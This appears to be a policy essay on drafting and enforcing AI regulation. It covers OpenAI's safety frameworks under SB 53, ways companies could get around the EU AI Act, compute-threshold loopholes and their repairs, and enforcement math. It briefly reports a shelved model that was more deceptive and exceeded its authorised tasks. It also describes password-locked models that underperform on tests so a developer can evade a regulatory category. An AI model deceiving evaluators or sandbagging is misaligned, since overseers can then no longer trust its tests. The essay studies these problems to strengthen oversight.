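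The new document brings OpenAI's definition of harm much closer to the statute's but is far less specific about safeguards. It omits both the sentence at the centre of the February dispute and the promise to halt. A company could now disregard both without violating the document that SB 53 makes binding. The state would instead have to show that the company had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk, and would then face a good-faith defence.

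One would expect this from a company that wanted to limit its legal exposure, but there are innocent explanations. The new document also serves as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, and summaries omit detail. OpenAI may also have wanted to be free to change its own policy as the science changes.

Other developers have also loosened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, which rates nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, KQED reported. Some of the other five may never have made such a promise, so the share of companies that backed away from one may be higher than four in nine. This does not show that the companies changed their wording to escape SB 53, since a developer might also drop a promise to pause because its competitors would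 not pause too.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, a clause like this allows the company to weaken its safeguards and still comply.

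### When OpenAI stopped itself

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is evidence that company-written rules can have some force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

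In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

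Fear of a fine probably doesn't explain why OpenAI shelved a nearly finished model, since doing so costs far more than the $1 million that SB 53 can impose for a violation. Internal standards can evidently matter to a company even when they are hard to enforce. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, while California was investigating, so it had more reason than usual to be careful. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a model failed the same tests without a recent attack or an ongoing investigation.

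### Who should write the terms

The best argument for company-written terms is that developers know more about their models than legislators do and can respond faster. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not depend on a compute threshold, and it covers distilled models whose capabilities increase unexpectedly. It also includes dangers that SB 53 does not mention, such as a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests. A legislature would have struggled to write such a document in 2025, and parts of it would already need replacing.

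However, a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose the imaginary company Alder promises to pause training if a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, while a rival promises only to take "appropriate measures". Both models solve 65%, and both companies carry on training. The state can fine Alder but would struggle to fine the rival, although the rival took the same risk, so Alder will probably choose vaguer wording next year. Johnston similarly complained in February that SB 53 demands little, since a developer can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

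Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them propose thresholds and safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how precise to be or how to interpret their own wording once a model is ready to sell. A statute can regulate precision and interpretation without setting any technical thresholds itself.

### What a statute could require

The law could require every commitment to have a **defined trigger**. For each capability that it considers dangerous, a developer would have to state how it tests for the capability, what result counts, which safeguard follows and when the safeguard must be in place. If the developer has no reliable test for a condition, it would have to treat the condition as met whenever this makes the safeguard apply. Alder's version of the disputed OpenAI sentence might then read:

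> If we rate a model High for cybersecurity, or cannot rule out that rating, we will start monitoring it in real time before more than 100 employees use it or it runs for more than an hour without human approval of each action. Testing counts as use. This applies whatever the model's level of autonomy.

A company could still set its thresholds too high, but outsiders could see that it had. The regulator would also need the power to reject a framework that left out a trigger. Otherwise, a company could save itself trouble by not defining any.

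To prevent companies from reinterpreting their commitments after the fact, a statute could treat any statement that narrows a commitment as an amendment, even if the company calls it a clarification. SB 53 requires a justification only for a "material modification", so a company can say that it is just explaining what it always meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to companies' frameworks. A company penalized under a vague rule has less reason to object that it lacked fair warning if it chose the words itself.

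Amendments should take effect only after publication, so that a model is governed by the version in force when its developer starts to use or release it. Each dated version should stay online with its changes marked. An emergency exception could let a company tighten a safeguard immediately, since nobody needs advance warning of that. The developer should also have to list any safeguard that appears in its other published policies but not in its binding framework, and explain the omission. OpenAI would then have had to explain publicly why the halt was missing. This duty might discourage some companies from publishing voluntary policies at all, so it should require only an explanation and not make every such promise binding.

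Finally, someone outside the company should read the framework before it takes effect and write down what it requires in a few likely situations. The reader would need to judge only whether two careful people would agree on when the safeguards apply, not whether the safeguards are good enough. The commentator who wrote "probably" in April 2025 found the weak sentence in OpenAI's framework ten months before the company had to rely on it. An auditor could do this kind of review. The Illinois House unanimously passed an audit mandate for frontier AI in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

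## Testing a draft definition and closing its gaps

An outside reader can also check a statutory definition for weak wording before it becomes law, and the drafter can ask people to look for ways around it. Yew and colleagues look for such workarounds in the EU AI Act, using a method from computer security in which a company hires people to break into its own systems.

### Attacking the draft

Yew and colleagues call the conduct they look for "avoision", because it sits between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They list only strategies that comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and are worth the company's money. The last criterion rules out many workarounds that nobody would use. They cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing one AI system into compliance. A €20,000 workaround is therefore a serious threat to the definition, but a €2 million one is a threat only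 if a company can spread the cost over many products.

They then sort the strategies into three tiers, according to which part of the law a company tries to escape.

| Tier | What the company gains | Precedent outside AI | Strategy under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The law doesn't apply at all | Seed producers created new crops with radiation and chemicals, which the rules on genetic modification did not cover | Run the AI outside the EU and have a person there turn its output into a decision about someone in the EU |
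| Exemptions | Some or all duties disappear | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Present commercial development as research |
| Categories | Lighter duties | Chrysler designed its 2001 PT Cruiser to count as a light truck, which faced weaker environmental rules than a car | Sell an education tool as a general-purpose model |

The AI Act's drafters anticipated part of the first strategy. The act covers foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU, a rule meant to prevent circumvention, according to its preamble. A company could still argue that only the person's decision, not the system's output, reached the EU. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems make the education strategy harder, because a use can count under them if the provider does not consistently exclude it.

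A drafter can turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. Describe the danger without mentioning the proxy. "Models that could help someone attack a power grid" is a danger, but "models above 10^26 operations" is not.
2. Take each word of the definition and look for the smallest change to the product, the company, its contracts or its paperwork that would make the word untrue.
3. Cross out changes that are illegal, that remove the danger, or that cost more than the duties.
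4. Repair the cheapest one left, then attack the new text from the beginning, because the repair has added words of its own.

The people who look for loopholes in the draft definition should include an engineer who knows which changes would cost a company little, someone who writes product descriptions, and a lawyer who has advised companies on staying outside a law. The drafter is a poor choice, because people tend to read their own sentences as they meant them.

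### Which predictions have come true

In 2025, Yew and colleagues found few documented cases of avoision of the AI Act. There are still few as of December 2026, partly because the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

Companies have withheld products from the EU, however. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, there. It blamed unpredictable regulation, though its complaint was mainly about data protection law. Keeping a product out of the EU altogether doesn't defeat the AI Act's purpose, since nobody there is exposed to it. But Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 only stop people and companies based in the EU from building on the multimodal models, and people there may still use products that others have built on them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly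 excluded a model from the EU, the duties for it pass to whoever brings it in as part of a product, and that company may know little about how the developer trained it.

There is also evidence of what Yew and colleagues call open-washing. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, and Meta describes Llama as open source, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use it. Meta used the label before the act became law, so it probably didn't choose the label to avoid those duties. The Commission's guidelines now exclude models with such licence limits from the exemption.

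Yew and colleagues report that researchers have trained language models to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. A developer could use this trick to make a model look too weak for the systemic-risk category. A company could also try to escape the act by sending AI output through a person abroad or by relabelling commercial work as research. No company is publicly known to have used any of these strategies, though outsiders would struggle to detect them.

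### Measuring whether readers agree

Attackers look for ways around a definition whose meaning is clear. A drafter can test whether the meaning is clear by having several people independently classify AI systems from the same descriptions.

Suppose two readers classify 100 systems, and each marks 30 of them as high-risk.

| | Reader B: high-risk | Reader B: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: high-risk** | 20 | 10 |
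| **Reader A: not high-risk** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 systems, which sounds good. But two people who marked 30 systems each at random would also agree on many of them. Both would choose "high-risk" with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both would choose "not high-risk" with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond that:

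kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call anything from 0.61 upwards "substantial", but this is only a convention. A kappa of 0.52 is a poor result for a law because, as the table shows, the readers agreed on only half of the 40 systems that at least one of them marked as high-risk. With 100 systems the estimate is also imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.34 and 0.71.

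Raw agreement is even more misleading when few systems are high-risk. If two readers each mark five of 100 systems as high-risk and have only one in common, they still agree on 92 systems, but kappa is about 0.16. A drafter should therefore include plenty of cases near the boundary and compare kappas only between drafts tested on the same mix of cases.

The 20 disputed systems are more useful than the score. For each one, readers should mark the word or phrase that decided their answer. If 12 of the disputes depend on "safety component", the drafter knows to rewrite that term. If readers disagree because the system's description leaves out a fact, such as whether a person checks the output, the definition may be fine.

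Readers can agree perfectly on how to apply a definition that is easy to avoid. If they know a model's operation count, they will agree on whether it exceeds 10^26, even when its developer stopped at 0.98 × 10^26. Readers can also agree and be wrong. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into three classes and reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.69. They agreed most about paperwork duties and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI, a question that took more judgement. The paper cautions that people with the same professional background may agree because they share an interpretation. A drafter should therefore recruit readers who would be on opposite sides of a dispute, such as a vendor's lawyer and an inspector.

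### What readers have made of the AI Act

The best-known early test was appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), which classified 106 systems under the draft EU AI Act. The systems came from ten business functions, such as marketing and personnel. appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
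| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

Between 18% and 58% of the systems could have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Nine of the ten personnel systems were high-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Some doubts were about questions a drafter could have settled in a sentence, such as whether AI with a safety-critical function is still a safety component if a backup would prevent the harm.

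The study reported only one classification per system, so it did not measure agreement. It also relied on short public descriptions, which probably made some systems look more ambiguous than they were. appliedAI wanted the negotiators to make the criteria more precise, so it had some interest in finding them unclear.

A later study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), applied the final act to many more products, taking the riskiest one from each of 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on each classification, and two people then checked it. They could not classify 69 of the products, or 11%. About a quarter of the other 559 were high-risk.

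The models' vote matched the final label in 89.6% of the 559 cases. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.84, but that is too high, because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own. Nearly all the corrections were to the 49 low-risk start-ups that the models had labelled high-risk. The models missed no high-risk ones. The study also left out the Article 6(3) exemption, the part of the classification that requires the most subtle judgement. The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% is therefore weak evidence that the final act is clearer than the draft.

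In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how people who build AI systems use the EU AI Act. At one large company, 78 employees classified their own systems with an online questionnaire, 11 of them under observation. Several misread the questions about prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. "Safety component" caused trouble partly because EU machinery law defines the same term differently. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. They opened the definitions and examples more than any other help. Since each person classified a different system, the study cannot show whether two people would classify the same system the same way.

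Drafters can use language models as inexpensive extra readers of a definition. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where the answer could depend on keywords. A drafter can test a definition for this weakness by describing one product to the model in two ways, once as a "candidate ranking tool" and once as a "document organiser". If the label changes, a vendor could probably change it too by rewording its product description.

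A drafter can take some test cases from appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which contains 641 systems. The institute warns that most of them come from industry and that it used criteria that predate the Article 6(3) exemption.

### Repairing a compute definition

Suppose a first draft reads:

> A frontier model is a model trained in a single run using more than 10^26 operations.

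The attackers come back with this list.

| Way around | What the imaginary company Alder does | Largest single run |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the training | Trains a model with 0.6 × 10^26 operations, stops, and continues with another 0.6 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| Divide the work | Has a partner carry out the second run | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| Start from a finished model | Enlarges or fine-tunes a model that took 0.9 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
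| Learn from a larger model | Trains a small model on the answers of one above the threshold | 0.2 × 10^26 |
| Compute later | Lets customers run the model for much longer on each question | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Stop short | Ends the run early | 0.98 × 10^26 |

The words "in a single run" cause the first problem, so the drafter replaces them with "in total" and counts every run that set or changed the model's parameters, plus every run used to produce any parameters it started from. Alder's two runs now add up to 1.2 × 10^26. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly bans platform companies from splitting up a service to stay below the Act's user thresholds.

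This repair keeps the test nearly as certain, since it is still a number. But whether a model is covered can now change after release, so developers have to keep a running total of compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they calculate that a model needs about 14.4% more compute for a measurable improvement of 2% in its predictions. If the original developer could use this allowance, it could train a model with 0.99 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with nearly 15% more, reaching almost 1.14 × 10^26 without officially crossing the threshold. The original developer should therefore count all its fine-tuning, while the allowance suits outsiders who modify someone else's model.

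Alder's partner might be a subsidiary or an independent company under contract. The drafter adds a rule that companies that train a model together count as one developer, whatever their contracts say. The regulator would look at who paid for the chips, who chose the data and who can use the result. An outsider that modifies a finished model would become its developer if it adds more than 15% to the number of operations already used to train it. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to another's 9 × 10^25 adds 22%, so it would be covered.

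Closing gaps in a definition makes firms less certain how the law applies to them. An investor that pays for chips may wonder whether it has become a developer, and a company that modifies a model needs a figure that only the original developer knows. The law can let the company rely on a written statement of that figure unless it has reason to think the statement is false.

**The definition should cover models that learn from larger ones.** Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to deal with distillation. The law could cover every model whose "teacher" was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold by a factor of ten for such models. The first option would cover even a student's weekend project if it used such a teacher. The second would cover fewer models, but the evidence for a factor of ten is thin. That evidence comes largely from older and much smaller models, and Pistillo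 and Villalobos partly infer savings in compute from savings in size, which may not be equal. In the experiments they cite, the saving in compute ranged from 60% to a factor of 50.

Under the lower threshold, a model trained on a frontier model's answers would be covered if it took more than 10^25 operations. It would then be a frontier model itself, so a model distilled from it would be covered on the same terms, which closes a gap in New York's 2025 text. The small model in the table took 2 × 10^25 operations, so it would be covered, but one that took 3 × 10^24 would not be.

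The drawback here is that nobody can say exactly when one model has learned from another. The internet is full of text that chatbots wrote, so almost every new model has learned something from older ones. Examples of what is and isn't covered would help more than another adverb. The law could state that a developer is covered if it generates a trillion words with a frontier model for training, but not if it collects ordinary web pages that happen to include chatbot text. The list should be non-exhaustive, as the Commission's list of high-risk systems is, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026).

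**A compute threshold should be paired with a power to designate models.** The remaining strategies make a model more capable in ways the compute count doesn't capture. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the effect of each technique into an equivalent number of operations. Because enlarging an existing model can reduce the training compute needed by 20% to 76%, they suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for enlarged models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. When a model uses extra compute at the time of use, they would add the training compute this replaces to the model's total. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount replaces about a hundredfold increase in training compute, with different figures for mathematics and coding.

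These conversions would soon be out of date and are easy to get wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos, in their own example of the last one, describe a ten-thousandfold increase as a thousandfold one. A developer could also dispute which technique it had used. A simpler rule would let an agency designate any model that reaches a published score on tests of dangerous capabilities, with the model run at the highest setting customers can buy. Developers would have to notify the agency of models above 10^25 so that it knows what to test.

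This repair has the biggest drawback so far, because a developer below 10^26 can no longer be sure that it is outside the law. Publishing the scores in advance, starting the duties only after notice, and imposing no penalty for the period before notice would limit the harm. The power also covers the model that stopped at 0.98 × 10^26, and the agency doesn't have to prove why Alder stopped. A state without an agency to do this work would need a lower threshold instead.

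### What tax law shows about general clauses

The attackers will eventually find a loophole that none of these repairs closes. The usual answer in tax law is a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement made mainly to escape a rule.

The legal scholar David Weisbach made the best-known case for such clauses in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Legislators normally leave rare situations out of detailed rules because covering them isn't worth the effort. This fails in tax law because when a rare transaction is taxed too lightly, people rearrange their affairs to use it, and it stops being rare. Legislators who rely on rules alone must therefore cover every unusual transaction, which makes the rules longer. A general clause makes these transactions unprofitable, so the rules can stay short. The same should be true of compute thresholds. Few developers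 would now split a model's training into two runs, but many might if the threshold applied to each run separately.

In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada used a general anti-avoidance clause to disallow tax deductions that complied with the wording of a specific rule. That rule stops a company from using its old tax losses after someone else acquires control of it, and control means enough votes to elect a majority of the board. In 2008 an investor made a deal with a company, later called Deans Knight, that had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. The contract gave the investor much of the practical power over the company without a majority of the votes. An AI developer could use the same kind of contract to keep an affiliate's revenue out of its total. But the ruling came 15 years after the deal, and by then an AI model would have been obsolete for more than a decade.

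Since the mid-1990s, a US Treasury regulation that critics consider a failure has let the IRS recast a partnership's transactions if a principal purpose was to cut the partners' taxes substantially in a way that conflicts with the intent of the partnership rules. Critics called it vague and overbroad from the start. IRS agents needed clearance from headquarters to use it, and courts have mostly dealt with abusive partnerships on other grounds. *What's in a name*, a law review article on the regulation, concludes that it failed and blames tax practitioners, the IRS and the Treasury. It recommends a simpler rule that the government intends to enforce. Gunn (2001), in *The Use and Misuse of Antiabuse Rules*, views the regulation more favorably, because taxpayers can also learn from such regulations which transactions are not abusive.

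Judges had developed their own anti-abuse tests long before that regulation. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law* (2020), explains that these tests traditionally weigh the facts of a taxpayer's case but ignore the statute the taxpayer is using. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so results are inconsistent. Choi would treat the tests as presumptions that a statute's wording or purpose can rebut. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study of court opinions on corporate tax abuse, gives more reason to expect predictable rulings. It finds that more than a century of opinions together show where legal planning turns into abuse. AI law has no such body of cases, so in its early years a general clause would leave companies much less certain of what is allowed than the same clause does in tax.

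A general clause that lets the regulator disregard an arrangement works well against splitting and relabelling, but poorly against stopping just short of the threshold. If Alder divides a training run between two companies, the regulator can ignore the division and add up the operations. But if Alder stops at 0.98 × 10^26 operations, the regulator has no arrangement to disregard, because the remaining operations never took place.

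### The repaired text

With a general clause at the end, the definition might read:

> A frontier model is a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations in total. The total includes every run that set or changed the model's parameters, or any parameters it started from, whoever carried out the run. A model is also a frontier model if its developer deliberately trained it on the outputs of a frontier model and its own total exceeds 10^25. Companies that train a model together are one developer, regardless of their contracts. A company that modifies another's model becomes its developer if its changes add more than 15% to the earlier total. The agency may designate any other model that reaches the agency's published score for dangerous capabilities, and duties begin 60 days after notice. The agency may disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to keep a model or developer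 outside this definition and the result would defeat the purpose of this Act. The agency must publish its reasons within 90 days of opening a case.

The clause about arrangements reduces certainty the most because it depends on motive. The deadline is meant to prevent a delay like Canada's, and the published reasons would gradually supply the examples that AI law lacks. As a further safeguard, British tax authorities must get an opinion from an independent panel before they use the general clause.

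The drafter should now give this version to the same kinds of readers as the first one. They will agree less often, because they have to judge what counts as "deliberately", "together" and "main purposes", while the first draft only required them to check a number. If they agree too rarely, the drafter should remove the general clause first. The agency can already designate a dangerous model without proving a motive, so the clause mainly adds protection against companies that hide who the developer is, and a more precise definition of "together" could provide much of that protection.

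## Updating definitions and checking how firms classify themselves

The repaired definition of a frontier model depends on an agency that publishes test scores and designates models. Somebody also has to replace the 10^26 threshold when training methods improve, and find companies that have wrongly classified themselves as outside the definition. The EU has the legal power to do both but few staff to do the work. California leaves updating the numbers to its legislature and checking companies' classifications to its Attorney General.

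### Who can change the text

The European Commission can change several of the AI Act's definitions by delegated act. It can change the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, add or remove uses in Annex III, and add, modify or delete conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption. These powers last for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also revoke them at any time.

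The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. A chatbot companion for lonely people probably fits none of these areas, so covering it would take new legislation. To add a condition for exemption, the Commission needs concrete and reliable evidence that the systems it would exempt are harmless. No change to the conditions may reduce the overall level of protection.

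There is no sign that the Commission has used any of these powers, even for the compute threshold, which it had planned to review in 2026.

Meanwhile, the legislature amended the act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal. A delegated act needs three to six months for objections after the Commission has finished drafting it, so delegated acts may save less time than their designers hoped. But the legislators were hurrying to finish before 2 August, when the high-risk rules would have begun to apply, and the original act took more than three years.

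An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have allowed faster updates by letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed this power, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. There was a decent argument for removing it, since the Attorney General would have both decided which developers the law covered and brought lawsuits against them.

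California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. State statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a new threshold is unlikely to apply before 2028. The yearly review doesn't have to cover "catastrophic risk", although companies can dispute that term just as easily.

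In New York, the Department of Financial Services could decide by rule which operations count toward the 10^26 threshold. But an agency can't normally change a number set by statute, so changing the threshold itself would probably require legislation.

| Change | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold, Annex III uses, Article 6(3) conditions | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Drafting plus three to six months |
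| New area in Annex III | Parliament and Council | Eight months at best, probably years |
| California's 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice | About a year after the advice |
| New York's counting rules | Department of Financial Services | Not fixed |
| New York's 10^26 | Probably the legislature | Not fixed |

### How often to change a number

Suppose better methods let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the computing power. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A threshold set at 10^26 operations and updated only every three years would by then be 27 times too high, so it would miss models well above the capability it was meant to catch. With yearly updates, it would never be more than three times too high.

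Frequent changes cause problems of their own. Every review gives companies another chance to lobby, and a large developer can take part every year while a small one or a consumer group may not be able to. Frequent changes also make it harder for companies to plan. If an agency halves the threshold to 5 × 10^25 while a developer is 7 × 10^25 operations into a run, the developer acquires duties that it had no reason to prepare for. Companies can also stay just below a new threshold, as the firms in He's simulation did.

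The statute could save time by lowering the threshold automatically by a fixed factor each year. But experts disagree about whether the threshold should fall or rise. Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25, while critics in Europe complain that 10^25 already covers too many models. An automatic reduction would commit the law to lower thresholds before that dispute is resolved, which could be a mistake.

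A better compromise is to let an agency move the threshold within limits set by the legislature, say between 10^25 and 10^27. The agency could do this once a year on a fixed date, publishing its reasons and evidence. The new threshold should apply to every model released more than six months later, regardless of when training began. If it applied only to later training runs, developers would have a reason to start runs early to keep the old threshold.

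### What an exempt provider must record

Updating keeps a definition covering the right systems, but under the AI Act providers first decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. Suppose Rowan, the imaginary vendor of hiring software, sells a module that summarises each job application in 80 words. Rowan decides that this is only a preparatory task and claims the Article 6(3) exemption. It must document its assessment before the module goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see it. Rowan must also register the module in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

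The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have abolished registration for exempt systems. The final text does not include that change, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

They did shorten the entry by deleting point 7, a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and point 9, the list of member states where it is available. A provider must still file its name, the system's name and intended purpose, the condition it relies on and whether the system is still on the market.

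Rowan's entry would therefore show that it relies on the condition for preparatory tasks, but not why it thinks an 80-word summary is preparatory, so an applicant or a researcher couldn't judge the claim. An inspector in Spain couldn't tell from the entry whether Spanish employers can buy the module. Legislators wanted to reduce paperwork, but Rowan has to write out its reasoning for its own files anyway, and copying a few sentences into the database would take very little time. Drafters elsewhere should keep the requirement to summarise this reasoning in the database.

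A bigger gap is that registration covers only providers that admit their system has a use listed in Annex III. If Rowan says that its module only shortens documents and has nothing to do with hiring, it claims no exemption and registers nothing. A company can therefore leave less of a record by interpreting the law more aggressively. The law could close this gap by requiring a short entry from any vendor that knows a substantial share of its customers use the product in an Annex III area.

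The penalty for not registering is also uncertain. The act's list of breaches that carry a maximum fine of €15 million doesn't include failure to register an exempt system, so national law has to set a penalty. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the amendment makes a breach of any applicable provision punishable, including provisions that aren't on that list.

None of this has been tested, because the rules on classifying Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027.

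### Reclassification and fines

Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption must evaluate the system. If the authority finds the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider must correct every copy it has made available in the EU, so a finding by one country's authority can affect sales in all 27 member states. A provider that misses the deadline can be fined.

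The authority can also fine a provider for misclassifying a system, but only if the provider did so "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. This protects companies that make honest mistakes in applying a difficult test. It also protects a company that obtained a favourable legal opinion before launching the system, because the opinion is evidence of good faith even if a lawyer wrote it to order. Such a company might eventually have to comply, but it would not be fined for the delay.

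A drafter could keep the defence of honest error but make it harder to abuse. A provider could lose the defence if it wrote no assessment before launch, left facts it knew out of the assessment, or described the system differently to customers. An inspector can prove each of these from documents, without having to show what the managers were thinking.

### When a fine outweighs the saving

Whether a fine deters misclassification depends on how likely the authority is to detect it. Suppose a company saves an amount S by misclassifying a product. If the authority catches it, the company pays a fine F and has to spend S on compliance after all. With a detection probability of p, misclassification stops being profitable when

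p × F > (1 − p) × S

which means

p > S ÷ (S + F)

If Rowan has a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine for a firm of its size is 3% of turnover, or €600,000. If Rowan saves €200,000, the expected fine exceeds the expected saving once the detection rate is above 200,000 ÷ (600,000 + 200,000), or 25%. If the authority can prove intent in only half the cases it detects, the average fine falls to €300,000 and the required detection rate rises to 40%.

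| Invented case | Saving | Expected fine if caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan, maximum fine | €200,000 | €600,000 | 25% |
| Rowan, intent proved in half of cases | €200,000 | €300,000 | 40% |
| Vendor with turnover of €5 billion, maximum fine | €2 million | €150 million | 1.3% |
| Developer under SB 53, one violation | $6 million | $1 million | 86% |

The formula leaves out the customers a company may lose when an authority rules against it, which would lower the necessary detection rate, and the benefit of delaying compliance costs for years, which would raise that rate. Even so, EU fines for large companies look adequate at almost any realistic detection rate, while those for small vendors don't.

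Suppose 1,000 exempt systems are registered in a country, 100 of them wrongly. The authority can examine 20 a year, and a typical product sells for three years. If the authority picks systems at random, it examines 60 in that time and finds about six of the 100 wrong ones, a detection rate of 6%. To deter Rowan at that rate, the fine would have to be about €3.1 million, more than five times the legal maximum. But if better information helps the authority choose, so that half the systems it examines are wrongly exempt, it finds 30 of the 100, and the maximum fine is enough. The deleted summary matters because the authority could choose those 60 systems by reading 1,000 short explanations, which would take much less work than requesting 1,000 full assessments.

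These numbers also depend on the authorities existing. The deadline for telling the Commission which body was the single point of contact for the act was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### The AI Office and model providers

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require providers to correct problems and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can fine a provider for refusing a request for information even if the model breaks no other rule (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

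*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July after consulting on a draft in the spring. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' work, so that the provider can't learn the test questions and train for them. When it chooses outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

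In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

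These powers are strong against a provider that the Commission already suspects, but they help much less with finding a model whose developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations and has never had to notify anyone. To find such models, the AI Office relies partly on information from other people. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be outsiders' only source for a model's true compute total.

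The July amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built on general-purpose models, if the same company or group made both. The earlier wording covered only systems and models from the same provider, so a group could have changed its supervisor by putting the two in different subsidiaries. Rowan, which builds on another company's model, would still answer to a national authority. A national authority that suspects a problem with a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to look into it, and the office has four months to say whether it will act. The procedural rules for these cases were still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for better protection for third parties who supply information.

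### Staff and first cases

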